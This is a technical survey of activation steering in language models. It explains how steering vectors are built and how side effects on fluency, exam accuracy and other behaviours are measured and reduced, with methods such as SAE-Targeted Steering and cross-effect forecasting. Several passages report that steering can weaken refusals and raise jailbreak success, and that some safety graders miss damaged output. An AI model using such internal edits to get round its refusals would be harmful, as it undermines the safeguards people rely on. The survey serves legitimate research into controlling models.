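# Methods for limiting the side effects of activation steering

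## What activation steering is and how its side effects are measured

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. The most common version adds a fixed vector to these activations. A suitable vector can make the model refuse dangerous requests more often, flatter the user less, or write more cheerfully. The edit adds almost no computation, and the engineer can adjust its strength or turn it off at any time.

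Activation steering strong enough to change the target behaviour often also makes a model write worse text, get more exam questions wrong, and answer unrelated questions differently. Researchers have built a range of methods for keeping the intended change while limiting these side effects. Judging the methods requires knowing something about where the side effects come from and how well the usual tests detect them.

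### The edit

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, slightly simplified, one layer makes two additions:

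m = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h (next layer) = m + FeedForward(Norm(m))

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, FeedForward works on each token separately, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the model converts h into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so a vector inserted at a middle layer persists to the output, along with whatever the later layers compute from it.

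Steering exploits this. At a chosen layer the engineer replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. Doubling the length of v and halving α gives the same edit, so strengths from two different papers mean little side by side.

The vector v is usually a difference-in-means vector. One collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, runs the model on both, averages the activations at one layer for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) made a vector for caution from requests such as how to hotwire a car, each with a refusal and with a compliant answer. They subtracted the average final-token activation for the compliant answers from the average for the refusals. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead generated 500 responses under an instruction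 to show a trait such as joy, and 500 more under the opposite instruction or from an empty prompt, and averaged over all the tokens of each response. To illustrate with invented numbers, if activations had only two components and averaged (2, 5) on refusals and (1, 1) on compliant answers, v would be (1, 4), and steering at α = 0.5 would move an activation of (3, 3) to (3.5, 5).

The engineer also has to choose where to add the vector. Ong, Sim and colleagues added it at a single layer, at every token of the prompt and answer, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). Stickland and colleagues also added theirs at every token, but in layers 2 to 22 of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open chat model from Meta.

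### Why unrelated answers change

The vector αv is the same for every prompt, so a question about the French Revolution gets the same push as a request for a bomb recipe. The effects also compound across tokens, because attention uses the activations of earlier tokens, which already contain the vector. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports an extreme case in an appendix. When the edit was applied to every token instead of only the last token of the prompt, the best settings of competing steering methods performed very badly on a multiple-choice exam, and the model wrote fragments of web addresses instead of answers.

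The vector usually carries more than its label, too. Refusals differ from compliant answers in caution, but they may also be shorter and more apologetic, and the subtraction keeps every such difference. Geometry makes this worse. Much work on steering assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction f in activation space, so that f·h, the product of the two vectors, gives the amount of that concept in an activation. Steering then changes the amount by

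f·h′ − f·h = α(f·v)

which is zero only for concepts at right angles to v. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all the concepts that one did not mean to touch. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct they found that accuracy on six benchmarks fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. That fits the geometric account, although a harder push might raise the one and lower the other whatever the geometry. Ong and colleagues tested the entanglement on behaviour itself, and found that steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33–50% of the pairs they tried.

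*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) measures how pure a vector is, meaning how consistently it introduces the same concept. The test uses the vector to steer answers to a set of general instructions. Another language model then names the most prominent concept that steering introduced into each answer, and a text-embedding model measures how similar those concepts are. A vector that introduces flattery on one prompt and exclamation marks on the next scores low.

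Researchers can examine the mixture directly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, in which nearly all the weights c are zero for any one activation. The directions are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. An engineer can steer by setting one feature's weight to a high value, or can use the SAE to find out what a difference-in-means vector contains. Nguyen and colleagues point to two drawbacks, which are that each model and layer needs its own SAE and that a feature-by-feature account leaves out the tendency of some features to be active together.

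Apart from mixing concepts, steering may put the model into states it handles poorly. Stickland and colleagues found the loss of performance unsurprising, since training never exposes a model to steered activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves part of this idea. Only finitely many prompts fit into a model's context window, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Given random initial weights and smooth activation functions, adding a difference-in-means vector almost surely leads to a state that no prompt can produce. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token will miss at the next. The theorem is limited as an explanation of damage because it concerns only exact matches. It holds even for a vector too small to change a single word, and a steered activation may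 still lie very close to a natural one. The distance between them presumably matters more, and it depends on α.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how the damage grows with α, measuring it by cross-entropy, the average penalty a model incurs for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next in ordinary text. A fully trained model is at a minimum of this penalty, so a small push along v in either direction raises it. The increase is proportional to α², which means it roughly quadruples when a weak steering strength is doubled. They derived this for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, then ran real models on a million tokens of web text and found that cross-entropy followed the same U shape around α = 0 in all of them.

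The quadratic law fails when α is far from zero. The steering vector then outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and the model predicts the same next token whatever the prompt. At α = 200, models steered towards joy had words like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among their ten most likely next tokens. There may be a usable range at intermediate values of α, where words related to the target have become likely but the predictions have not yet collapsed onto a handful of them.

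### What the usual tests detect

According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an evaluation of steering should measure the target effect at several steering strengths, the effect on behaviours that should not change, and the general loss of capability. Most evaluations measure only some of these, using a mix of the tests below.

The most direct measure of side effects is fluency, or coherence, as scored by a second language model that reads the steered text, often on a scale of 0 to 2. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared such a judge's scores with their own on 1,200 continuations, which they scored without knowing where each had come from. Agreement was decent on fluency (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It was poorer on whether the text followed its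 instruction (0.46), mostly because the judge gave full marks to vague answers that the human markers faulted.

The same experiments cast doubt on perplexity, an older measure that takes less computation and is low when another language model gives the text high probability. Its rank correlation with judged fluency was zero. One steered model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over, which is awful text but very predictable, so its perplexity is low. The number of distinct words divided by the total number of words had a correlation of 0.81, though it may not be sensitive enough to detect damage subtler than repetition. A well-written wrong answer will also score well on any measure of fluency.

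MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and yields one accuracy figure that is easy to compare. Macocco and colleagues object that factual recall has little to do with the styles and personas that people usually steer, and that choosing among given options does not test the writing that steering tends to damage. They have a point, but open-ended tests can't replace MMLU either, because MMLU sometimes detects more damage. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steers only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary for honesty. On Llama-3.3-70B, neutral text also fell on the wrong side, so the method steered harmless inputs. MMLU accuracy dropped by 16 points, a sharper fall than on the other two benchmarks, which both used open-ended answers.

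One of those two was MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations on subjects such as roleplay, maths and coding, in which GPT-4 marks the model's replies out of 10. Stickland and colleagues preferred it to the simplified MMLU used in earlier steering work because it is closer to what people want from a chat assistant. Their unsteered Llama-2-7b-chat scored 6.53. With steering multipliers of size 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the score fell to 6.24, 6.05 and 4.67, so most of the loss came in the last step. They estimate that losing one point can be roughly equivalent to halving pre-training compute. Eighty questions is a small sample, though, and a low score can have different causes. A system prompt urging the same model to be careful lowered its score to 3.54 without any steering, because the model refused many harmless requests.

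KL divergence skips the marking and compares predictions. If P is the steered model's probability distribution over the next token and Q the unsteered model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t. Take an invented case with only two possible tokens, in which the unsteered model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2. If steering moves these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. A shift to 0.79 and 0.21 gives only 0.0003, and identical predictions give zero. At 0.6 and 0.4 the divergence is about 0.10 even though "yes" is still the likeliest token, so a multiple-choice test would record no change at all. The order matters: swapping P and Q in the first case gives 0.19.

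Measuring side effects with KL divergence requires a retain set, a sample of prompts on which the model should answer as before. Stickland and colleagues took theirs from a general question-answering dataset. The measurement holds only for prompts like those in the retain set. They relied on this limit when they penalized KL divergence over ordinary questions. Jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's refusals, look nothing like ordinary questions, so the penalty left steering effective against them. A retain set of English chat would likewise not reveal damage to the model's Welsh or its knowledge of tax law. KL divergence also does not account for meaning, so a shift in probability between two synonyms can raise it as much as a shift between the right and the wrong dose of a drug.

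Safety tests check whether a model complies with harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones. Testers report the first as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Capability scores measure neither failure. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on the trivia test TriviaQA by less than 5%, while jailbreaks succeeded more often. Safety tests can also miss incoherent output. For one of their jailbreak benchmarks, Stickland and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5, the grader, to count nonsensical output as having no problematic content, so a model that steering had reduced to gibberish would be graded as safe.

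### Comparing methods at an equal effect

All these tests yield a loss, and anyone can shrink a loss by turning α down. Suppose two methods for making a model more formal, with numbers invented for the purpose. Method A, at the strength its developers recommend, makes 60% of answers formal and costs 8 points of MMLU. Method B, at its own recommended strength, makes 20% formal and costs 2 points. B looks four times gentler. Now vary the strength of both and read off the cost at each level of effect:

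| Answers made formal (invented) | MMLU points lost with A | MMLU points lost with B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 3 | 7 |
| 60% | 8 | out of reach |

A does less damage than B at every level of effect that B can reach. Each row compares the methods at the same level of effect, and each column, drawn as a line, is one method's trade-off curve. Real curves can cross, and then the better method depends on how much effect one wants. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) plot such curves for prompting, fine-tuning and steering methods, rather than a single operating point for each.

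One of two ways to compare the curves is to fix the size of the target effect and compare the loss of capability. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) does this for models with weights stored at lower numerical precision, where the same α no longer produces the same effect. For each model, it finds the strength at which the target effect reaches a set fraction of its maximum (half, or failing that 0.4 or 0.3) and subtracts the capability score there from the unsteered score. It drops any run in which the original 16-bit model loses too much capability at all three fractions. This makes the remaining figures more reliable, but it also leaves some of the worst damage out of the average.

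The other approach limits the accuracy loss and compares how strongly methods steer within that limit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) allows a steering strength only if accuracy on each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, falls by no more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. It applies the limit to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so noisy measurements count against a method. A strength of zero is always allowed, so a method that cannot steer within the limit is recorded as having no effect. A table of accuracy losses alone would show only that the method caused no loss.

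Stickland and colleagues gave a model extra training so that it would tolerate steering. They attacked both the original and the retrained model by writing the opening of a harmful answer and letting the model continue, which worked on the unsteered original 92% of the time. Steering at the same multiplier brought the success rate to 74% in both models, but the original then scored 4.67 on MT-Bench and the retrained model scored 5.17. Steering had lowered the original's score by 1.86 points, so the training recovered about half a point of that loss. The attack test used only 50 harmful requests, so a real gap of several points in attack success between the two steered models could easily go unnoticed.

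Comparing the side effects of steering methods can be badly misleading if their target effects are not matched. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, Nguyen and colleagues found that Angular Steering, which rotates activations and keeps their length, preserved performance on other tasks but achieved the target behaviour less than 10% of the time. Plain vector addition achieved it 30–40% of the time but reduced performance by 10–20%. Macocco and colleagues saw a similar pattern when comparing model types. Instruction-tuned models, the kind that companies deploy as chatbots, stayed almost perfectly fluent under three steering methods, but they scored barely higher than unsteered models at bringing a given concept into the text. Most of that fluency reflects steering that did very little. A claim of "no capability loss" therefore needs to include the target effect, measured at the same steering strength and on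 the same model.

Methods meant to lower the whole curve can intervene in four places. They can change how the vector is chosen or fitted, either by predicting a candidate's other effects before anyone uses it or by penalising changed outputs on a retain set during fitting. They can keep the edit out of directions that carry other abilities. They can leave unrelated prompts unsteered. Or they can change the weights, either by training the model to tolerate steering or by steering during fine-tuning and removing the vector before the model is used.

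## Choosing a steering vector by predicting what else it will change

An engineer who could predict what a steering vector would change besides its target could reject the worst candidates or build a better vector. The labels on SAE features seem to provide this information. For example, an engineer can add the wedding feature's direction, called its decoder vector, to make a model talk about weddings. If the label is right and the feature represents only weddings, the label already describes most of what the vector will change.

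### What raw features cost

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias or politics. For every feature, accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well at strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond them. Within that range, a feature's label did not reliably predict what steering it would change. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9%.

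A feature's label describes the text on which the feature is active, but adding the feature may not produce more text of that kind. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) similarly points out that features trained to reconstruct activations may not be useful for steering. Anthropic did find a feature for "multiple perspectives" that tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the test without lowering accuracy on it. However, Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which left visible noise in its plots, so it could have missed small losses of capability.

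Steering with several features at once can have much larger side effects. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of feature edits. The tool writes examples with and without the behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions under 14 such requests, writing out their reasoning before each answer. GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning out of 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

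| | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | MMLU, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | MMLU, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 53% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79% |

These averages understate the side effects of steering toward a trait that the model's answers mostly lack. Without steering, answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 out of 5 for professionalism, so there was little to add. They scored only 1.0 for humour, and adding it to the 8B model reduced accuracy to 32% and coherence to 1.4. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if the model did not mark its answer, so part of the lost accuracy reflects text too garbled to grade rather than lost knowledge.

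They ran the tool only at its default strength, which gives one point per method instead of a trade-off curve. A lower strength might have kept most of the behaviour. Still, on the 8B model, Auto Steer with the request in the prompt beat Auto Steer alone on behaviour, coherence and accuracy, so the tool alone lost more coherence and accuracy than it had to for the effect it got.

Default strengths can easily be too high. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) steers GPT-2-small, an old and very small model, towards positive sentiment by amplifying SAE features. Increasing the strength from 1.5 to 2.1 raised the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts from 98.9% to 99.2%, while perplexity rose from 86 to 126. Macocco and colleagues found that perplexity is a poor guide to fluency, but the extra strength clearly added almost nothing to the target effect.

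### Reading a vector with an SAE

Labels are unreliable, so we would rather measure what a vector contains. The simplest way is to feed the vector to an SAE and see which features activate. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that this gives misleading answers. They studied a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

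An SAE computes the weight of each feature roughly as

c = σ(w·h + β)

where h is the activation, w and β are numbers that the SAE learned for that feature, and σ turns negative values into zero. Ordinary activations share a large component that is there whatever the text, and β has learned to cancel it. A difference-in-means vector lacks this component, because the subtraction removes it. It is also much shorter than an ordinary activation. The β terms then swamp everything else. The most active feature for the corrigibility vector scored 95.0, and the same feature scored 89.1 when Mayne and colleagues fed in a vector of zeros, which contains nothing at all. Four of the five most active features were the same in both cases. Lengthening the vector does not help, because the shared component is still missing.

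SAE weights cannot be negative, which causes a separate problem. Of the features active on either set of examples, 51.2% were more active on the examples without the behaviour. Adding the steering vector should push those features down, but the SAE can only give them a weight of zero. Worse, a push against one feature can look like a push towards another that points in roughly the opposite direction.

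Both problems come from giving the SAE a difference between activations. Mayne and colleagues suggest giving it ordinary activations from each set of examples and then subtracting one set of resulting weights from the other, which allows negative values.

### How SAE-Targeted Steering builds a vector

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use the SAE similarly but apply it to text that the steered model has written. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), learns from many such measurements which vector will raise a chosen feature.

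It starts with the effect of a single vector. The model writes many short texts with the vector added and many without it. All the texts then go back through the model up to layer 12, where an SAE with 16,384 features converts each token's activation into feature weights f(x). The effect of the vector is the difference between the averages,

y = average f(x) over steered text − average f(x) over unsteered text

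so y is a list of 16,384 numbers, positive for features that became more common and negative for those that became rarer. The results can be surprising. One feature is active on the names of months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, and the largest change of all was in a very common feature with no clear meaning.

The size of y depends on the steering strength α, and the same α may barely affect the model along one direction and badly degrade it along another. Chalnev and colleagues therefore choose α for each vector so that the model's cross-entropy rises by 0.5 above its unsteered value. This is strong steering. If cross-entropy is measured in natural-log units, as is usual, the steered model gives the actual next token about 61% of the probability it had without steering, on a geometric average.

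They repeat the measurement for 50,000 vectors, which they take from a larger SAE trained on the same layer. Each vector x, scaled to length 1, goes with its measured effect y, and a linear regression fits

y ≈ xM + b

Here M is a matrix with one column per SAE feature, and b is a list of 16,384 constants that the regression adds to its prediction for every steering vector. The features with the largest constants are active on a lot of text. They include several that respond to the marker at the start of each text and one that responds to repetition.

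Column j of M, written M_j, is the direction along which the regression predicts the largest rise in feature j. To target that feature, SAE-TS computes

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − λ · Mb / ‖Mb‖

and scales s to length 1. The double bars mean length, and λ is 1 in all the experiments. The vector Mb is the sum of all the columns of M, each multiplied by its constant in b, so it points towards the pattern that steering tends to produce whatever the vector.

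In an invented example, activations have two components and the SAE has three features, for weddings, football and garbled text. Suppose their columns in M are (3, 4), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and b is (0, 0, 0.5). Then Mb is (0, 1), the wedding column scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), and s is (0.6, −0.2), or about (0.95, −0.32) at length 1. Without the subtraction, the predicted rises are 5 for weddings, 0.6 for football and 1.6 for garbled text. With it, the predicted changes are 1.6, 0.9 and −0.6. Increasing the strength until weddings rise by 5 again makes garbled text fall by 2 and football rise by 3. In this example, the subtraction prevents the rise in garbled text, the side effect common to all vectors, but increases the rise in football.

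The formula does not constrain the other features. Chalnev and colleagues argue that the strength rule limits changes to them indirectly. A direction that disturbs many features raises cross-entropy quickly, so it gets a small α, and its measured effects on all features are small. The regression therefore learns the effect on feature j for a fixed amount of general damage, and M_j favours directions that have a large effect on that feature at that level of damage. The 50,000 training vectors are in effect matched on damage, but only by one measure, how well the model predicts ordinary text.

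### How well the vectors worked

Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a base model, meaning one without the extra training that makes a chatbot. They steered it to write about each of nine topics. For each topic and strength, they sampled 256 continuations of "I think", each 32 tokens long, and GPT-4o-mini rated how well they fit the topic and how coherent they were. They rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them. The table gives the highest product each method reached at any strength. The last column shows a variant of SAE-TS that solves M for the whole wanted effect.

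| Topic | Contrastive vector | Raw SAE feature | SAE-TS | Pseudoinverse of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.167 | 0.081 | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| Christianity | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 | 0.003 |
| Conspiracy | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.373 | 0.064 |
| French | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.319 | 0.191 |
| London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 | 0.072 |
| Love | 0.304 | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.268 |
| Praise | 0.133 | 0.265 | 0.284 | 0.064 |
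| Wanting to die | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.187 | 0.168 |
| Weddings | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 | 0.057 |
| Average | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.120 |

The contrastive vector, a difference-in-means vector, scored slightly higher than SAE-TS on Christianity and on conspiracy, where the gap is too small to matter. SAE-TS scored higher on the other seven topics. Unsteered text from this model scores only 0.64 for coherence, so a vector that always produced the topic without reducing coherence would score 0.64. The scores for London and weddings are very good by that standard.

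Those two topics also account for about two thirds of the average lead over the contrastive vector. On the other seven, SAE-TS averages 0.31, about a quarter higher than the contrastive vector's 0.25. Part of that lead may come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Steering with −Mb alone, without a topic, raised coherence from 0.64 to a peak of 0.72, and Chalnev and colleagues noticed that it also filled the text with proper nouns. They suspect that the judge may rate text with names in it as more coherent. Inflation of that size would explain perhaps half of the lead on the seven topics and very little of the lead on London.

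Comparing methods by the product of two ratings also doesn't quite match them on effect. A method that gets 0.9 for the topic and 0.4 for coherence has the same score as one that gets 0.6 for each, and two methods may peak at very different levels of effect. Chalnev and colleagues plot coherence against the topic rating in an appendix, but they base their main claim on the peaks.

The pseudoinverse can be used to find the steering vector whose predicted effects come closest to a chosen target, such as a rise in the London feature and no change in the other 16,383. It scored 0.072 on London, against 0.538 for SAE-TS's simpler formula, which doesn't try to keep every other feature unchanged. On average, the pseudoinverse did no better than the raw feature. A likely reason is that a steering vector has only a few thousand components, too few to hold so many features fixed, and the best compromise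 depends on thousands of small effects that the regression estimates badly.

The experiments also did not measure whether everything else stayed unchanged. Every continuation began from "I think" (or "Surprisingly," in a repeat with similar results), so the tests included no exam questions, requests the model should refuse, or prompts where the topic was out of place. The ratings can also miss changes within the topic. At strengths well above the best one, the London vector made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London, which would still score well on a topic rating.

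On the larger Gemma-2-9B, SAE-TS's average lead shrank, to 0.338 against 0.253, and the contrastive vector won four of the nine topics and tied on a fifth. SAE-TS can target only what its SAE has a feature for. The SAE for that model had no feature specific to London, so Chalnev and colleagues combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. They tried to get around this limit by using M to learn a single rotation that turns any decoder vector into a better steering vector. The rotation also applies to features from other SAEs on the same layer. Its average on Gemma-2-2B was 0.312, somewhat below that of SAE-TS.

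Once fitted, M can be used for every target, and later work has built on this. According to *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), Soo and colleagues' 2025 method, Feature Guided Activation Additions, combines a map like M with features chosen by contrasting two sets of examples.

### Subtracting unwanted features

One can also start with a difference-in-means vector and remove the features that do not belong, instead of building a vector from M. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to vectors made from only 50 pairs of examples, where accidental differences between the two sets are likely to be large. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five behaviours, including flattery and a preference for short-term rewards.

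Their method encodes the activations of the two sets separately and subtracts afterwards, so it avoids the errors that Mayne and colleagues described. It keeps every feature that is more active on the examples with the behaviour. GPT-4o-mini then reads the description of each of these features and judges whether it has to do with the behaviour. On average about 8 features passed and 104 failed. For short-term rewards, the features that passed included "urgency and limited time", and those that failed included numeric values and expressions of gratitude. The method adds up the decoder vectors of the failed features, weighting each by how active it was, to form a noise vector. It also looks for relevant features that the 50 pairs missed, about 10 on average, and averages their decoder vectors into a useful vector. The final vector is

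v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Success on open-ended questions averaged 45.6% with the original vector, 49.2% after subtracting noise, 52.8% after adding useful features and 56.4% with both. With 50 test questions for each behaviour, subtracting noise produced 9 more successes out of 250. Entropy, which falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped slightly with the subtraction alone (7.13 to 7.02) and was 7.12 with both changes. They tuned the three strengths separately for each behaviour, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

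The average of 104 irrelevant features to 8 relevant ones suggests many potential side effects, but the experiment did not measure any on unrelated inputs. The subtraction may not remove most of them, for three reasons. It deals only with features that the vector pushes up, and Mayne and colleagues found that about half of the relevant features get pushed down. It weights each feature by its activity on the examples with the behaviour, not by how much of it the vector contains, so it can subtract too much of a feature that is common everywhere. It also uses descriptions to decide which features are irrelevant, and Anthropic's results give reason to doubt that descriptions are reliable for this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) offers some support for the other half of the method, arguing that choosing features by activation statistics alone is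 not optimal and that including similar features improves steering.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

SAE-TS needs 50,000 rounds of steered text before it can predict side effects. Ong and colleagues set out to predict them from unsteered text alone, and to predict effects on behaviours that people recognise rather than on SAE features.

To check the forecasts, they first measured the side effects that steering actually caused. They listed 67 behaviours, including concision, humour, empathy and refusal of borderline requests, and made a difference-in-means vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept a vector only if steering with it changed its own behaviour in the intended direction. That left 52 vectors for Gemma-3-4B, 52 for Gemma-3-12B and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B. For each vector they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed fluent, judged by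 limits on perplexity and repetition. The steered model then answered each of 96 prompts four times at each of five strengths in that range. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4.

For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j as the strength of vector i increased. They averaged the slopes over all prompts and multiplied the average by the width of vector i's strength range. The result is the change in j from steering i across its full range, and it is one entry in what they call a cross-effect matrix. Filling the matrix took about 128,000 answers per model. They treated an entry as zero if it could plausibly be noise after correcting for the thousands of entries tested.

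Among the entries that survived, the median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. The largest effect on Gemma-3-4B came from steering it to explain its policies clearly, which raised initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. Steering tended to make answers either more expansive, with more examples, explanation and initiative, or more terse, and this single axis explained about 64% of the variance on each model. Many side effects listed separately may therefore be one change in how much the model elaborates. On the two Gemma models, changes in safety behaviours were mostly separate from this axis.

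Engineers often guess at side effects from the cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This works badly because cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, while the side effects in the matrix depend on which behaviour is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The best version of cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation between the matrix's entries. Similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so a vector that looks unrelated to refusal may still weaken it.

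The forecast treats the behaviour one steers and the behaviour one worries about differently. Ong and colleagues collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, with judge scores for all 67 behaviours, and fitted two things to them:

- a probe r_j for each behaviour, which is a list of weights that predicts the judge's score for j from an activation a few layers after the steering layer
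- a matrix W that predicts that later activation from the activation at the steering layer

To forecast the effect of vector v_i on behaviour j, they compute

forecast = (W v_i) · r_j

W estimates what the added vector becomes a few layers later, and the probe estimates how much of behaviour j is present in the result. Swapping i and j changes the estimate, as it should, because steering behaviour i can affect j by a different amount than steering j affects i.

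Ong and colleagues then hid one vector's measured effects at a time and compared them with the forecast. The average rank correlation was 0.35 on Gemma-3-4B, 0.39 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.35 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.15, 0.14 and 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to between 0.83 and 0.91, so the method still misses most of the predictable variation. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. Over all 67, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. The probes are the weak point, since the correlations improved clearly only on Gemma-3-12B when they steered the model and gave the probes the real change in activations.

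An engineer mostly needs to know which behaviours will change a lot, and in which direction. The forecast predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right for 68%, 78% and 71% on the three models, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Raw cosine similarity got 66%, 75% and 67%, and the difference between the two methods is within the noise. The main practical drawback of cosine similarity is that it needs a working steering vector for both behaviours, whereas the forecast needs only a probe for the behaviour at risk.

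The size of an effect is harder to predict. The tenth of effects that the forecast predicted would be largest included only 18–23% of the actual largest tenth, although the forecast got the sign right for at least 90% of those it caught. Listing the behaviours that steering generally moves most, whatever the vector, identifies large effects better, but this requires the measured matrix, which is available only after someone has run the resource-intensive experiment on that model.

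The forecast also does not predict lost fluency, because Ong and colleagues kept strengths within the fluent range. Nor does it cover exam accuracy or resistance to jailbreaks, which were not among their behaviours. The measurements also depend on the judge. When one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two rankings agreed well enough to meet a preset standard on only four.

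The length of Wv may be the most useful measure for choosing between vectors, and computing it requires no probe or steering. It predicted how vectors ranked by total side effects, with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Ong and colleagues had used lower strengths for the more disruptive vectors, and adjusting for strength reduced the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, the first of which could be due to chance. They compared vectors for different behaviours, whereas an engineer would usually be choosing between several for the same behaviour. They did not test whether, in that case, picking the vector with the shortest Wv does less damage at an equal target effect.

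## Penalising changes in the model's output on neutral prompts

Forecasts help an engineer choose between vectors that already exist. Another way to limit side effects is to measure them while fitting the edit and count them against it. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' next-token predictions on a retain set. The fitting procedure looks for the edit that maximises

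target effect − λ × average KL divergence on the retain set

The edit may be one vector, a separate vector for each token, or a set of multipliers on the model's internal units. The retain set needs no labels because the unsteered model's predictions serve as the correct answers. As a result, the method also penalises improvements on neutral prompts.

λ sets how much target effect the procedure gives up to avoid one unit of KL divergence. At λ = 0 this is ordinary steering, and at a very large λ the procedure makes no edit. Some methods instead set a limit ε on the KL divergence and maximise the target effect within it. Raising ε has the same effect as lowering λ, and varying either one traces a trade-off curve between target effect and KL divergence.

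The penalty can lower that curve only if the procedure can adjust something besides the strength, α. With a fixed vector, it can only reduce α, which moves along the vector's existing curve. If it can also adjust the direction, it may find one that gives the same target effect with less KL divergence.

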